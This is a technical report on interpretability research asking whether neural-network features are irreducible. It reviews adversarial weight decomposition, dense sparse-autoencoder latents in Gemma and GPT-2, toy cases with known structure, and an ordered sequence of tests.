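Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They started with 38,912 rank-one pieces for 24 weight matrices. Training left about 10,000 of these in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token.

The original model's loss was 2.71. The loss rose to 2.84 when the researchers weakened the unneeded pieces at random and to 2.94 when they removed them completely. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training. This is close to the result for the GPT-4 SAE in the first section, but here the researchers replaced the weights in every layer at once.

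The supposedly unneeded pieces still matter in some combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the original and altered outputs, which is zero if they are the same. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25.3 after 160 steps. They do not want complete robustness, because of the noise problem, but they consider this decomposition less robust than it should be.

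The number of pieces in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the researchers varied capacity over an eightfold range. By contrast, transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, used nearly every entry they were given. The difference comes from the removal test. If training split one mechanism into many narrow versions, the model would need only one of them on each input, but random removal would leave several others partly switched on, making their combined output too large. The stable count is good evidence against arbitrary splitting, but it does not show that each piece is indivisible.

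Two of the pieces are almost always active. One helps form the queries in the second layer's attention heads, and the model needs it on 96.7% of tokens. The other helps form the keys, and the model needs it on 99.8%. Together they direct attention to recent tokens across several heads. Their contributions are multiplied in the attention score, so they do compute something jointly. With 10,000 components, the merging rule would join them unless α were above about 370 bits, but it would treat two equally common pieces that never interacted in the same way.

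The researchers rarely used the merging algorithm, because they could interpret most pieces without it. They also did not tune α carefully. The algorithm considers only pieces that are needed at the same token, so it can miss mechanisms such as induction heads, whose query and key pieces may act at different positions.

### Other codes and other verdicts

Encoding each of the seven weekdays as two separate Cartesian coordinates wastes 1.95 bits. Using an angle and a radius removes the waste, because the angle takes 2.81 bits and the constant radius takes none. For general-purpose programming languages, a standard theorem shows that switching languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, however large the dataset. The theorem doesn't apply to the codes in these tests, which are much more restricted. Here the choice of coordinates changes the number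 of bits needed for every weekday.

Allowing one latent's code to depend on another can also shorten a description. In an example from Ayonrinde and colleagues, a conventional SAE might use one latent for birds and another for all other animals. A hierarchical code first encodes whether there is an animal and, only if so, whether it is a bird. The hierarchical code is always shorter, but the difference can be tiny. If 10% of inputs contain animals and 4% contain birds, the hierarchical code uses 0.566 bits per input instead of 0.570.

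For weights, the code depends on the network's architecture. Braun and colleagues point out that rank is defined layer by layer, so a computation spread over two layers can look more complicated than the same computation in one. Rank can also make two mechanisms look like one. If two circuits read different directions v₁ and v₂ but write along the same direction u, their sum is

uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ,

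which still has rank one. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a single piece took part in two unrelated computations.

They added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of inputs on which the model needs a piece. Replacing one piece with two that are each needed half as often, on different inputs, lowers the penalty by about one bit per use. An always-active piece that survives training has therefore stayed whole despite some pressure to split into parts needed at different times. Separating two parts that are both always needed brings no such reduction in the penalty.

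The rank of a weight matrix does not show how simple a computation is. A neuron that outputs (x₁ + x₂)² can compute the parity of two bits, yet its input weights form a single rank-one piece. A 50-dimensional identity matrix has rank 50 but only copies its input. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a short description of the weights is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, and that they have no general measure of how simple a computation is.

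Precision matters for activations as well as for weights. When the points of a continuous circle are rounded to a grid, halving the grid spacing adds about one bit to a joint code, because the points lie on a curve. It adds one bit to each of the two separate codes, so the waste from coding separately grows by about one bit with each halving. For the parallelogram of latitudes and longitudes, the waste settles near 0.36 bits. Comparing several grid sizes can therefore distinguish a thin curve from a filled region with slanted sides. With real activations, the growth stops once the grid is finer than the noise, because a noisy circle has some width.

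Any code we find gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest one. For the ideal weekdays we know the distribution, so the entropies give the exact minimum lengths for both codes. For a real network, researchers have to search, and there are far too many ways to group 10,000 pieces to try them all. The merging algorithm chooses partly at random so that it is less likely to get stuck on a poor grouping. If any computer program can be a description, no algorithm can find the shortest length for every dataset.

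If the best joint code found is shorter than the best separate code found, the parts may belong together, or the search may have missed a shorter separate code.

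## Are variables that are always active irreducible?

This question arises in practice mainly for dense latents. SAEs keep learning them although the training penalises frequent activity, and researchers often can't say what they represent, but neither fact makes them irreducible. Researchers had to find out whether dense latents reflect anything in the network before asking whether they could be divided.

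### The dispute over penalising them

OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the same dense latents appeared in many SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The densest was active on about 40% of tokens and activated more strongly later in the text. The next densest was active on about 35% and activated more strongly earlier in the text. The ten densest latents often included pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity near −1), and the less dense latent in each pair always seemed uninterpretable. The paper conjectures that these pairs result from an optimisation failure, with one latent cancelling the other's spurious activations.

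In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to train dense latents away. In *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, they point out that the usual penalty on the number of active latents depends only on their average frequency. One latent active on half of all tokens costs as much as ten latents active on 5% each. They added a term that grows with the square of the frequency, so a latent with frequency f costs, up to a constant factor,

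f + f²/f₀,

where f₀ is the frequency at which the second term overtakes the first. If f₀ is 10%, the single latent costs 3.0 and the ten latents cost 0.75 in total.

On layer 20 of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty removed nearly all the high-frequency latents, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. When the researchers weighted each latent's interpretability score by its frequency, the new SAEs tended to score higher than standard ones of the same type. But the researchers were unsure that this was an improvement. The dense latents might have been meaningful directions that nobody had interpreted yet, and the penalty might have split each one into several rarer latents that were just as hard to interpret. A commenter similarly worried that dense latents might be axes of a dense subspace or of a common multi-dimensional feature. One of the researchers replied that it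 was "pretty plausible that something pathological like that is happening".

Ten latents could each cover a short stretch of one number's range. An SAE's sparsity penalty favours them over a single dense latent, even though they usually take more bits to describe than the number itself. The lack of dense latents in an SAE trained with this penalty is therefore no evidence that the network's dense variables are divisible.

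The frequency penalty was still in use in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* presented a large public set of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, all trained with it. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemma Scope 2* that an aggressive version of the penalty eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. They also found that more frequently active latents were slightly less interpretable. That is a reason to dislike dense latents, but it isn't evidence that the network lacks dense variables.

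### Retraining without the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are a by-product of training. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, set the activations in the subspace spanned by its dense latents to zero, and trained a new SAE on what was left. If SAEs produced dense latents whatever the data, the new SAE should have learned some too, but it learned almost none. When the researchers instead removed the subspace spanned by an equally large set of non-dense latents, dense latents formed as before. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't remove dense latents, and their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

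This is good evidence that the density comes from the activations, but weaker evidence that the subspace contains variables that are themselves dense. A dense latent might only be picking up small contributions from many rare features. Zeroing its direction would delete those contributions too, so the latent would still not come back. The control also matched the number of latents removed but not the amount of variance, and some dense latents lie along high-variance directions.

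Sun and colleagues also compared the subspaces of dense latents, those active on more than 20% of tokens, across layers. Layers 0 to 4 largely share one such subspace and layers 10 to 22 share another, while the last few layers differ from both. Subspaces of 100 randomly chosen non-dense latents were nearly perpendicular from layer to layer. This is limited evidence that non-dense features persist less, because two random samples from dictionaries of about 16,000 latents would rarely include the same features even if every feature persisted.

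### Why one line becomes two latents

The opposed pairs have a simpler explanation than failed optimisation. To measure how common they are, Sun and colleagues gave each latent i the score

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ),

where e is a latent's encoder direction and d its decoder direction. Two opposed latents score close to (−1) × (−1) = 1. Two identical latents would as well, but the researchers checked and found that high scores occurred only when both cosines were close to −1. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The same trend appeared in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and in two types of SAE.

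*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives the pairs from an idealised SAE that encodes a single number x and is penalised in proportion to its total activation. The SAE can subtract a constant b, then use one latent to encode x − b when x is above b and another to encode b − x when x is below b. The total activation is then |x − b|, whose average is smallest when b is the median of x. Each latent is therefore active on at most half of the tokens. If more than half of the tokens share the lowest value of x, the median is that value and one latent is enough. Otherwise the best solution has exactly two latents, pointing in opposite directions, however large the dictionary is.

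This would explain why dense latents stay below 50%, even if the variable behind them has a value on every token. The proof doesn't strictly cover these SAEs, which limit the number of active latents rather than their total activation, but it shows that a pair can be the optimal solution.

An SAE that permits negative activations can represent the whole line with one latent. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes an SAE that keeps the largest activations by magnitude, along with their signs, and *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) introduces one with learned thresholds on both sides of zero. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, the dense pairs disappear when an SAE can use both signs.

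However, latents with opposite directions are not always halves of one variable. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examines a toy network that stored unrelated features along opposite directions to save space. One SAE latent had cosines close to 1 and −1 with two of these features, but it fired on every sample of the first and on no sample of the second. An SAE with signed latents would put both features into one latent and make them look like a single variable.

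The separability index can't detect this mistake, because a line can't be rotated into two parts. Two latents whose encoders point in opposite directions can hardly fire together, whatever the line represents, so the fact that they never do doesn't reveal the mistake either. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop abstract, reports this pattern for most dense latents. A better test would be to move the activation along the line. If the line holds one variable, the output should change consistently from one end to the other. If it holds two features, moving towards one end should bring in the first feature and moving towards the other end the second, with no meaningful scale between them.

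### Six classes of dense latent

Sun and colleagues then studied what the latents represent, mostly in a public set of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 latents per layer. They used automatic tests to sort dense latents into six classes. They chose the cutoffs for illustration and didn't expect the tests to be perfect.

| Class | Test | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | 0.4 in size |
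| Context binding | Share of changed completions that moved the way the steering predicts | 75% |
| Entropy control | Share of the encoder's length in the ten directions to which the output layer responds least | 0.2 |
| First letter | Share of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens with the same first character | 90% |
| Word type | How well "meaningful word" predicts when the latent fires (AUC, where 0.5 is chance) | 0.75 |
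| Principal component | Cosine similarity with the direction of greatest variance | 0.75 |

To test whether each dense latent tracks position, the researchers projected the activations from 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens onto its decoder direction. They used the projection instead of the latent's own activation because the latent is zero below its threshold, where the direction may still encode position. Latents that track distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph appear mainly before layer 10, while those that track distance from the start of the text appear throughout the model. The paragraph latents did not respond to extra line breaks that the researchers inserted for formatting, so these latents seem to track real paragraphs.

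If such a distance lies along a single line, it is irreducible only in the trivial sense. But a rank correlation only measures whether the projection tends to rise or fall with distance. If the network stores a position along a curve, as GPT-2 does with its position vectors, a pair of latents captures only the curve's projection onto one line. The test also can't show that later layers use the line, because it never changes the activations.

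The output layer barely responds to some directions in the residual stream, yet activations have large components along them. In layer 25, only 0.4% of latents pass the test for entropy-control latents, but 75% of those are dense, and these make up 40% of the layer's dense latents.

A direction that the output layer ignores can still affect the output through normalisation. Just before the output layer, the model divides the activation by its root-mean-square size. Write the activation as s + n, where n lies in the ignored directions and s is perpendicular to it. The logits are then roughly

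W s / √((‖s‖² + ‖n‖²)/d),

where W is the output matrix and d the number of dimensions. A larger n shrinks all the logits together, which makes the probabilities more even and so raises their entropy. If s has length 3 and n has length 4, removing n cuts the total length from 5 to 3 and makes every logit 1.67 times as large.

The experiment fits this account. Sun and colleagues replaced the activation's component along a latent's direction with a constant and measured how the output's entropy changed. Some of these latents had far larger effects than 50 randomly chosen ones. For the pair with the strongest effect, this replacement lowered the entropy, but by much less when the researchers froze the normalisation at its original scale. The pair's combined activation also correlated strongly with the entropy. Other latents in the class had almost no effect, so passing the test doesn't mean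 a latent controls entropy.

This is the clearest case of a dense variable with a simple representation and a non-additive effect. The variable lies along one line, but it divides every logit, so the result can't be written as the sum of a term for n and a term for s. An ablation test could find interactions between this line and almost anything else that affects the logits, but that would hardly make them one indivisible unit, because the computation splits into two simple steps, forming the logits and then scaling them. Every other direction also contributes to the length by which the model divides, though usually less.

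In layer 25, the final layer, 114 latents promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Of these, 21 are dense, which is 20% of the layer's dense latents. Latents of this kind are dense only in this layer. Each of the 21 is active on more than 10% of tokens, so on average more than two are active at a time, even though the next token has only one first letter. They behave more like adjustments to a set of likely letters than like a one-hot code.

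The class also includes rarer and narrower latents, such as one for tokens beginning with "br" that is active on only 0.6% of tokens. Sun and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting. The effects of these latents on the logits should roughly add, apart from the normalisation, so there is little sign of a joint computation at the output. It is unknown whether the network builds the signal for a whole letter from the narrower ones or the other way round.

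**Word types.** Some latents in early layers fire mostly on nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which the researchers call meaningful words. They compared the latents' firing with part-of-speech tags for about 200,000 tokens. The combined group predicted firing better than most single categories did, with an AUC of about 0.8 for many latents. For a yes-or-no predictor like this one, the AUC is the average of the share of firing tokens that are meaningful words and the share of silent tokens that are not. If both shares are 0.8, one in five firing tokens is not a meaningful word.

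A category that combines five others is an obvious candidate for division. The network might have one signal for all meaningful words, or separate signals for nouns, verbs and so on that overlap along one direction. An SAE can also obscure a dense grammatical category by giving parts of it to rarer latents. The post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* predicts that this will happen in standard SAEs and happen less in Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to keep broad concepts intact. Its example from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is a dense latent that responds very noisily to prepositions and subordinating conjunctions.

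One pair of opposed dense latents consistently lies close to the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance. The other dense latents have little of their length in the few directions with the most variance, so dense latents in general don't just reconstruct those directions. Changing the dictionary size or the number of active latents neither removed the pair nor produced many more like it. Nobody has a clear interpretation of the pair. High variance can come from one strong variable or from many weaker ones that share a direction, so this pair could easily be a mixture.

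### Latents whose meaning changes with the text

Some dense latents in the middle layers stay active over long stretches of text, and no fixed description seems to fit them. In one text, a pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from passages about looking for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated passages about healthcare from those about a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair acts as a register for which of the text's ideas is current.

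To test this, they let Gemma 2 2B continue texts of at least 400 tokens. They removed the component along the pair's line and added a push towards one end, twice as strong as the latent's earlier activation in that text. A second language model then judged whether the continuation was closer to the passages that had activated one latent or the other, or whether it was unclear. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the verdicts that changed with steering changed in the expected direction. They considered only pairs with at least 40 changes. If steering had no effect, at least 75% of 40 random changes would go in the expected direction about once in a thousand tries.

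For the eleven best pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it compared the continuation with passages from the same text, and 53% to 80% when it compared it with passages from other texts. The latents therefore have a specific effect within a text that doesn't carry over to other texts. The researchers concede that a very abstract but constant meaning is still hard to rule out.

If the register account is right, these latents take part in a computation that doesn't split into separate contributions. Let r be 1 or −1, and let A and B be the effects that the two ideas would have on the output. Selecting one of them gives

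(A + B)/2 + r(A − B)/2,

which is A when r is 1 and B when r is −1. The second term multiplies r by the difference between the ideas, so the effect of r depends on what the text is about. The register is still a single number. Only its combination with the text is indivisible, as with the parity of two bits.

The same results could occur without a register. The line might just overlap with the directions for many topics, with "casino" and "buyer" happening to lean towards opposite ends. A push along the line would then slightly favour one of two topics that the text had already made likely.

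The two accounts differ in where a topic should fall when it recurs in different texts. If the line merely overlaps with topic directions, casinos should nearly always fall on the same side, but if it is a register, their side could change from one text to the next. Sun and colleagues give examples of topics switching sides within a text, but do not report how often a given topic lands on each side across texts. Showing that the computation is joint would also require swapping the texts' ideas and the register's value, separately and together, and comparing the effects.

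### Sums of rare features and misplaced axes

Sun and colleagues say they have explained less than half of the dense latents, and they give two warnings about all of them. The first is that a dense latent may be a noisy sum of sparse features. If just 11 independent features are each active on 1% of tokens, at least one is active on 10.5% of tokens. With 100 such features, the figure is 63%. A latent that responds slightly to all of these features would count as dense even though each feature is sparse.

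Second, dense latents may span the right subspace along the wrong axes. Suppose two variables are always active. An SAE can represent them with two pairs of opposed latents, aligned either with the variables' true directions or with any other axes in the same plane. Either way, about two latents are active on each token, so limiting the number of active latents does little to favor the true directions.

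There is evidence that this happens. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points find the same dense subspace but not the same dense latents. Sun and colleagues also found that latents correlated with the distance from the last full stop tend to correlate with the distance from the last line break. Full stops and line breaks often occur together in ordinary text, which explains part of this overlap, but some latents may be blends of the two distances. The cutoff of 0.4 can't exclude blends, because a latent that mixes five independent, normally distributed variables in equal parts has a rank correlation of about 0.43 with each of them.

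To check whether an always-active line is only a noisy sum of sparse features, one can subtract the contributions of known sparse features from the activations and measure how much variation remains along the line. The known features should not come from an SAE with a frequency penalty, because its rarer latents may be pieces of the dense variable. A second test is to patch only the line, using values it takes on other tokens. If the line carries a real variable, its meaning should transfer. For a position line, a value from late in a sentence should make a full stop more likely. A noisy sum should transfer much less, because each contributing feature points mostly in other directions. The shape of the distribution is less useful, because a sum of many small contributions tends to look normally distributed, and therefore separable along any axes.

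One can test for misplaced axes by training a linear probe to predict a known variable, such as sentence position, from the whole dense subspace, and comparing it with the best single latent. If the probe does much better and finds the same direction for SAEs trained from different starting points, the variable has a stable axis that no single latent captures. Patching along that axis should then change the effects of sentence position without changing those of paragraph position. This test only works for variables that someone has thought of. For the unexplained latents, one would have to search for axes that are as independent as possible and test those by patching.

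None of the later studies discussed here makes either comparison. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* explains why a dense line becomes two latents, but it assumes that the line holds one variable. Signed latents change how many dictionary entries an SAE needs to represent a line, but not what the line contains. McDougall and colleagues removed the latents that these comparisons would test, so anyone who tries them on Gemma 3 will first have to train SAEs without the penalty.

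## Do the tests give the right answer when the structure is known?

Nobody knows the correct way to divide a real dense latent, so when two tests disagree about one, we can't tell which is mistaken. In a small constructed case, we choose the parts and how the output depends on them, so we know the answer in advance. Five such cases reproduce most of the confusions that arise with real networks:

- an always-active number with 256 equally likely values, which the network reads linearly;
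- two independent numbers along perpendicular directions, which the network adds;
- a weekday at one of seven evenly spaced points on a circle, which the network reads by giving each day a logit and picking the largest;
- one random bit stored twice, where the output is the sign of the sum of the two copies;
- three independent bits, each 1 or −1, whose product is the output.

Only the circle has a representation that rotation fails to split for a non-trivial reason, and only the parity requires a joint computation. The number is always active but has neither property.

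The verdicts in the table were calculated for this report from the tests' definitions and are not experimental results. Ablation sets parts to zero, and its effect is the change in the output for the numbers, in the correct day's logit for the circle, and in accuracy for the bits. The scrubbing column shows the loss recovered under the finer hypothesis that the output is a sum of one term per part. Under this hypothesis, any joint term can be taken from another input.

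| Case | Separability and mixture | Joint ablation | Scrubbing | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-active number | Not applicable: a line has no second coordinate | Not applicable: there is only one part | Not applicable: there is only one part | One unit: 8 bits whole, 9.40 as 16 latents |
| Two added numbers | Reducible: the coordinates are independent | Additive: removing both removes x + y | 100%: there is no joint term | Divisible: separate codes waste nothing |
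| Weekday on a circle | Irreducible: 1.95 bits shared at the best rotation, 29% of points on one line | Additive: the losses cos²θ and sin²θ add up to 1 | 100%: the logit is a sum of two terms | One unit: separate codes waste 1.95 bits |
| One bit stored twice | Reducible: after a 45-degree rotation, one coordinate is constant | Interaction of +50 points: either copy is enough | 100%: each copy supplies half the sum | One unit: 2 bits separately, 1 together |
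| Parity of three bits | Reducible: the bits are independent | Interaction of −50 points per pair: losing any bit ruins the output | 0%: the whole output is a joint term | Divisible: 3 bits either way |

### Disagreements between the tests

Two of the four tests, separability and description length, classify the circle as one unit because each coordinate carries information about the other. Ablation and scrubbing classify it as additive because each coordinate contributes its own term to the logit. Both results are correct, because the first describes the representation and the second describes the computation.

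The conclusion from ablation would change if we measured accuracy instead of the logit. With random tie-breaking, zeroing the vertical coordinate lowers accuracy by 71.4 points, zeroing the horizontal one lowers it by 69.4, and zeroing both lowers it by 85.7. The interaction is −55.1 points, slightly larger in magnitude than for a pair of parity bits, even though the network still only adds two terms and picks the largest logit.

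Plain addition can also look like a joint computation. Suppose x and y are evenly spread between −1 and 1. Removing either one raises the mean squared error of their sum by 1/3, and removing both raises it by 2/3, so the interaction is zero. If we use mean absolute error instead, removing either one raises it by 1/2 and removing both raises it by 2/3, so the interaction is −1/3.

The interaction between the two copies of the duplicated bit is as large in magnitude as that between any pair of parity bits, so ranking by magnitude would not separate them. But the copies' interaction depends on setting them to zero. If we instead replace one copy with its value on a random input, the copies disagree half the time. The network's output is at chance on those inputs, so accuracy falls by 25 points. Replacing both copies lowers it by 50, so their interaction is zero. The parity pair's interaction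 stays at −50, because accuracy falls by 50 points whether we replace one bit or both. In this case, resampling avoids the false alarm from the copies and still detects the parity interaction.

Scrubbing the duplicated bit under a hypothesis that leaves out the second copy recovers only 50% of the loss, even though deleting that copy does not increase the loss. This is because scrubbing scrambles the copy instead of deleting it, and a scrambled copy can cancel the good one.

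Separability and description length also disagree about the duplicated bit, although the separability index is itself a difference between code lengths. The index allows a rotation before coding, which can put both copies on one axis. In the description-length column, the copies stay separate, so the second one takes an extra bit.

Ablation and scrubbing can test the always-active number only after someone proposes parts for it. An SAE might use two opposed latents, one for each half of the line. At most one is active on any token, so zeroing both has the same effect as zeroing the active one, and the interaction is zero on every measure.

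We could also write the number in binary. Its eight digits are independent, coding them separately takes 8 bits, the same as coding the whole number, and a linear readout adds up their contributions. The number is therefore reducible to eight parts under the ablation, scrubbing and description length tests. It is irreducible only if we require a split to be a rotation.

### Where to start with parity

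The separability test's result for the parity bits is correct for the representation but would be wrong if applied to the computation. Description length also misses the computation unless we include the output as another variable. Joint ablation detects the computation, but the result depends on the starting point. The table gives the effect of a single bit and the interactions within larger groups, in points of accuracy.

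| Size of group | Removing bits from the intact network | Adding bits to an empty baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One bit | 50 | 0 |
| Two bits | −50 | 0 |
| Three bits | +50 | +50 |

Testing single bits and pairs reveals the parity only when we start from the intact network. The three-bit interaction has the same size in both columns because it uses all eight combinations of present and missing bits. But it is positive even when we start from the intact network, so the rule that positive interactions suggest copies fails for groups of three. For parities of more bits, the sign continues to alternate as the group gets larger.

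In experiments that patch between two prompts, the choice of prompts can also hide the parity. Suppose the corrupted prompt flips all three bits. Corrupting one bit in the clean run then flips the output, and restoring one bit in the corrupted run flips it back. Noising and denoising agree exactly, as they would for addition, because flipping the other two bits leaves their product unchanged. The parity can still be detected by summing the effects. Each bit alone changes the output as much as all three together, so the three single effects add up to three times the joint effect.

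Comparing the two directions of patching can misclassify a computation. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses this comparison to distinguish AND, OR and ADDER gates in a one-layer toy transformer. An AND gate fails when any input is missing, so noising finds all its inputs, but restoring one input alone has no effect. An OR gate shows the opposite pattern, and an ADDER responds in both directions. Searching in both directions should therefore separate the three gates, although some ADDERs are classified as AND or OR when the two results differ in granularity. A three-bit parity would also be classified as an ADDER when all its bits are flipped, because it then responds in both directions.

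### Networks with planted computations

Researchers can also build whole networks whose computation they know. Tracr, for instance, compiles a program into the weights of a transformer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between each component and its bypass in all 129 Tracr programs in InterpBench, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits. In 99 of them, every interaction was below 0.00001 in size. For the other 30, they looked at each component on each input pair, and the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

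The interactions are so small because Tracr stores each program variable in its own perpendicular subspace, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only if an operation that uses the patched component also uses something else that differs between the two prompts, for example when it compares two counts. The 99 programs can therefore be used to measure how often a test for non-additivity reports an interaction that isn't there, but not how often it misses a real one. Measuring misses would require the other 30 programs, or new ones with more comparisons and products.

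InterpBench also trains new transformers to follow the compiled circuits. Their weights are closer to those of ordinary networks, and their parts may interact more than those of the compiled networks. But training a network to follow a chosen circuit is hard. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the same training procedure to 30 further candidates, and only 8 passed its reconstruction check.

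Interactions are easier to build into a formula. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) uses eight functions with known structure, including a sum with one product, an exclusive or, and a product of three inputs. In one case, two inputs are strongly correlated but never multiplied together, which tests whether a method mistakes dependence in the data for a joint computation.

The study runs each test on the true function and on models fitted to noisy samples of it. Any error on the true function comes from the test. A fitted model may contain interactions that the true function lacks, and a test that detects them is correct about the model. For a trained network, the right answer depends on the function it learned, which may differ from the one its designers intended.

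The product of three inputs, 10x₁x₂x₃, is a weaker test than it looks, because a method could miss the three-way interaction completely and still do well. When each input is evenly spread between 0 and 1, a sum of separate contributions from the three inputs explains 73% of the function's variance, according to a calculation made for this report. Terms for pairs explain another 24%, and only 2.7% requires all three inputs, compared with 100% for three-bit parity.

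Aghilar and colleagues trained small networks on the parity of three bits, with an irrelevant fourth input. Their three-number profile was mainly synergistic for the three parity bits and separated them from the irrelevant input. On another synthetic dataset with eight continuous inputs, the estimates correlated at 0.98 with the true unique contributions and 0.91 with the true pairwise synergies. The rank correlations were only 0.58 and 0.55, which Aghilar and colleagues attribute to ties, because each true role is either present or absent. These results are encouraging for small networks, but none of the inputs was a chain or copy that the network had built itself.

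### Activations with planted geometry

Other benchmarks consist only of activations, so they can calibrate tests of representations but not tests of computations. Engels and colleagues tried their two indices on four synthetic clouds of points. One cloud had 64% of its points in the best band and counted as a mixture. Another had only 8% in its best band, but it counted as separable because its coordinates shared little information. The intended answer for a third cloud is unclear, because the plot's heading labels it irreducible but, according to the caption, both indices indicate that it is reducible.

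Their test of clustering SAE latents was also easier than a real network would be, because the two planted circles were never active together.

Sometimes researchers disagree about the right answer even when they know the structure. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* puts groups of mutually exclusive features in its toy network. Each group is a single feature by the paper's own standard, but divisible under the mixture condition.

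*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a much larger benchmark, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Every feature is a single direction, and the most frequent has a base firing probability of 40%, so some features are both dense and one-dimensional by construction. If a test labels one of these a multi-dimensional irreducible feature, the result is a false positive caused by the feature's density.

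Some features in the benchmark also form hierarchies, in which a child fires only when its parent does, and more strongly when the parent fires more strongly. Because their strengths are dependent, the pair fails the separability condition. But if the child is sometimes off while the parent is on, the pair can still be split under the mixture condition, which is a good reason to use both indices.

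The best type of SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained reached an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting these features, where 1 is perfect. Linear classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, which encourages them to mix features. One type rebuilt the activations better than the others but matched fewer of the true features. An SAE can fail to separate features cleanly even when all of them are lines, so its failure on a real network is no evidence that the network's features are irreducible.

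*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains SAEs on the same synthetic data and tests whether the scores researchers use to measure SAE quality on real models rise with true quality. The same procedure would suit tests of irreducibility, but SynthSAEBench contains no multi-dimensional features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso leave them for future work, noting that SAEs are hard to evaluate on such data.

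*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) does plant such features. Its dataset has 128 features in 128 dimensions, half of them lines and half curved shapes, and each sample is a sum of four. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) calls this kind of dataset the Manifold Zoo and scores how well a single dictionary unit reconstructs a feature's contribution. A perfect score is 1. Single SAE latents score 0.36. Grouping latents after training raises the score to 0.65 with the better of two methods and 0.60 with the other. When the features are correlated, these scores fall to 0.59 and 0.41.

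Block-sparse featurizers, whose units are small subspaces instead of single directions, score 0.77 with or without correlation. These scores may be optimistic for real networks, because one featurizer's best setting in *Structuring Sparsity* allowed exactly four active blocks. That was the true number of active features, which nobody would know for a real network.

Bhalla and colleagues use a similar benchmark with eight kinds of curved feature. They point out that an SAE could use most of its capacity on large shapes and treat a small circle as noise. Different shapes share latents when few latents are active, and the latents for one shape split into several groups when many are active. These are errors in finding the subspace, and the indices can't correct them afterwards.

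The Manifold Zoo includes disks, which could expose a weakness of the separability index. By our calculation, the coordinates of an evenly filled disk share only 0.21 bits at every rotation. The index is higher, at 0.36 bits, for the slanted parallelogram made from two independent numbers, so no threshold can classify the disk as irreducible and the parallelogram as reducible. Whitening the data first solves this problem, because it turns the parallelogram into a square and leaves the disk unchanged.

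Another useful case would be a circle that arises from separate features, like the month circle in the network of Prieto and colleagues. The benchmarks also don't include different planted computations on the same planted shape. A first version would need only two small networks that store weekdays at the same seven points, one that reads out the day and one that adds two angles.

### An order for the tests

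The constructed cases suggest that a representation that splits in an early test should still go through the later ones, because the network may combine its parts.

1. Count the directions that the variable's activations fill. If there is only one, the representation is irreducible only in the trivial sense. This avoids mistaking an always-active number for something complex, and it merges exact copies within the same activation.
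2. Whiten those directions and compute both indices over all of them together, with shuffled data of the same size for comparison. Whitening prevents independent variables from looking joined just because their directions are slanted. The shuffled data shows how much apparent dependence comes from a small sample.
3. Repeat the measurement on inputs where the candidate variables vary independently. For distances from the start of the sentence and the paragraph, one could keep sentence distances of 1 to 10 and paragraph distances of 11 to 50, and sample every combination equally. This removes dependence that comes from the text.
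4. Remove the proposed parts separately and together, and measure the logits. For three or more parts, include every pair and the whole group, starting from both the intact network and an empty baseline. This catches a parity whose inputs looked divisible, and it shows that a linearly read circle involves no joint computation.
5. Repeat any removal that shows an interaction with values from other inputs. Then delete one part permanently to check for copies, and remove the earlier part while holding the later one at its normal value to check for a chain. These checks rule out two common causes of interactions that involve no joint computation.
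6. Scramble only the joint term and see whether performance falls. This excludes interactions that the network produces but the task doesn't need.
7. Compare the description lengths of the remaining splits, including the cost of the dictionary. This rules out needlessly fine divisions, such as 16 latents for one number. It comes last because the inputs of a parity take the same number of bits whether or not the network combines them.
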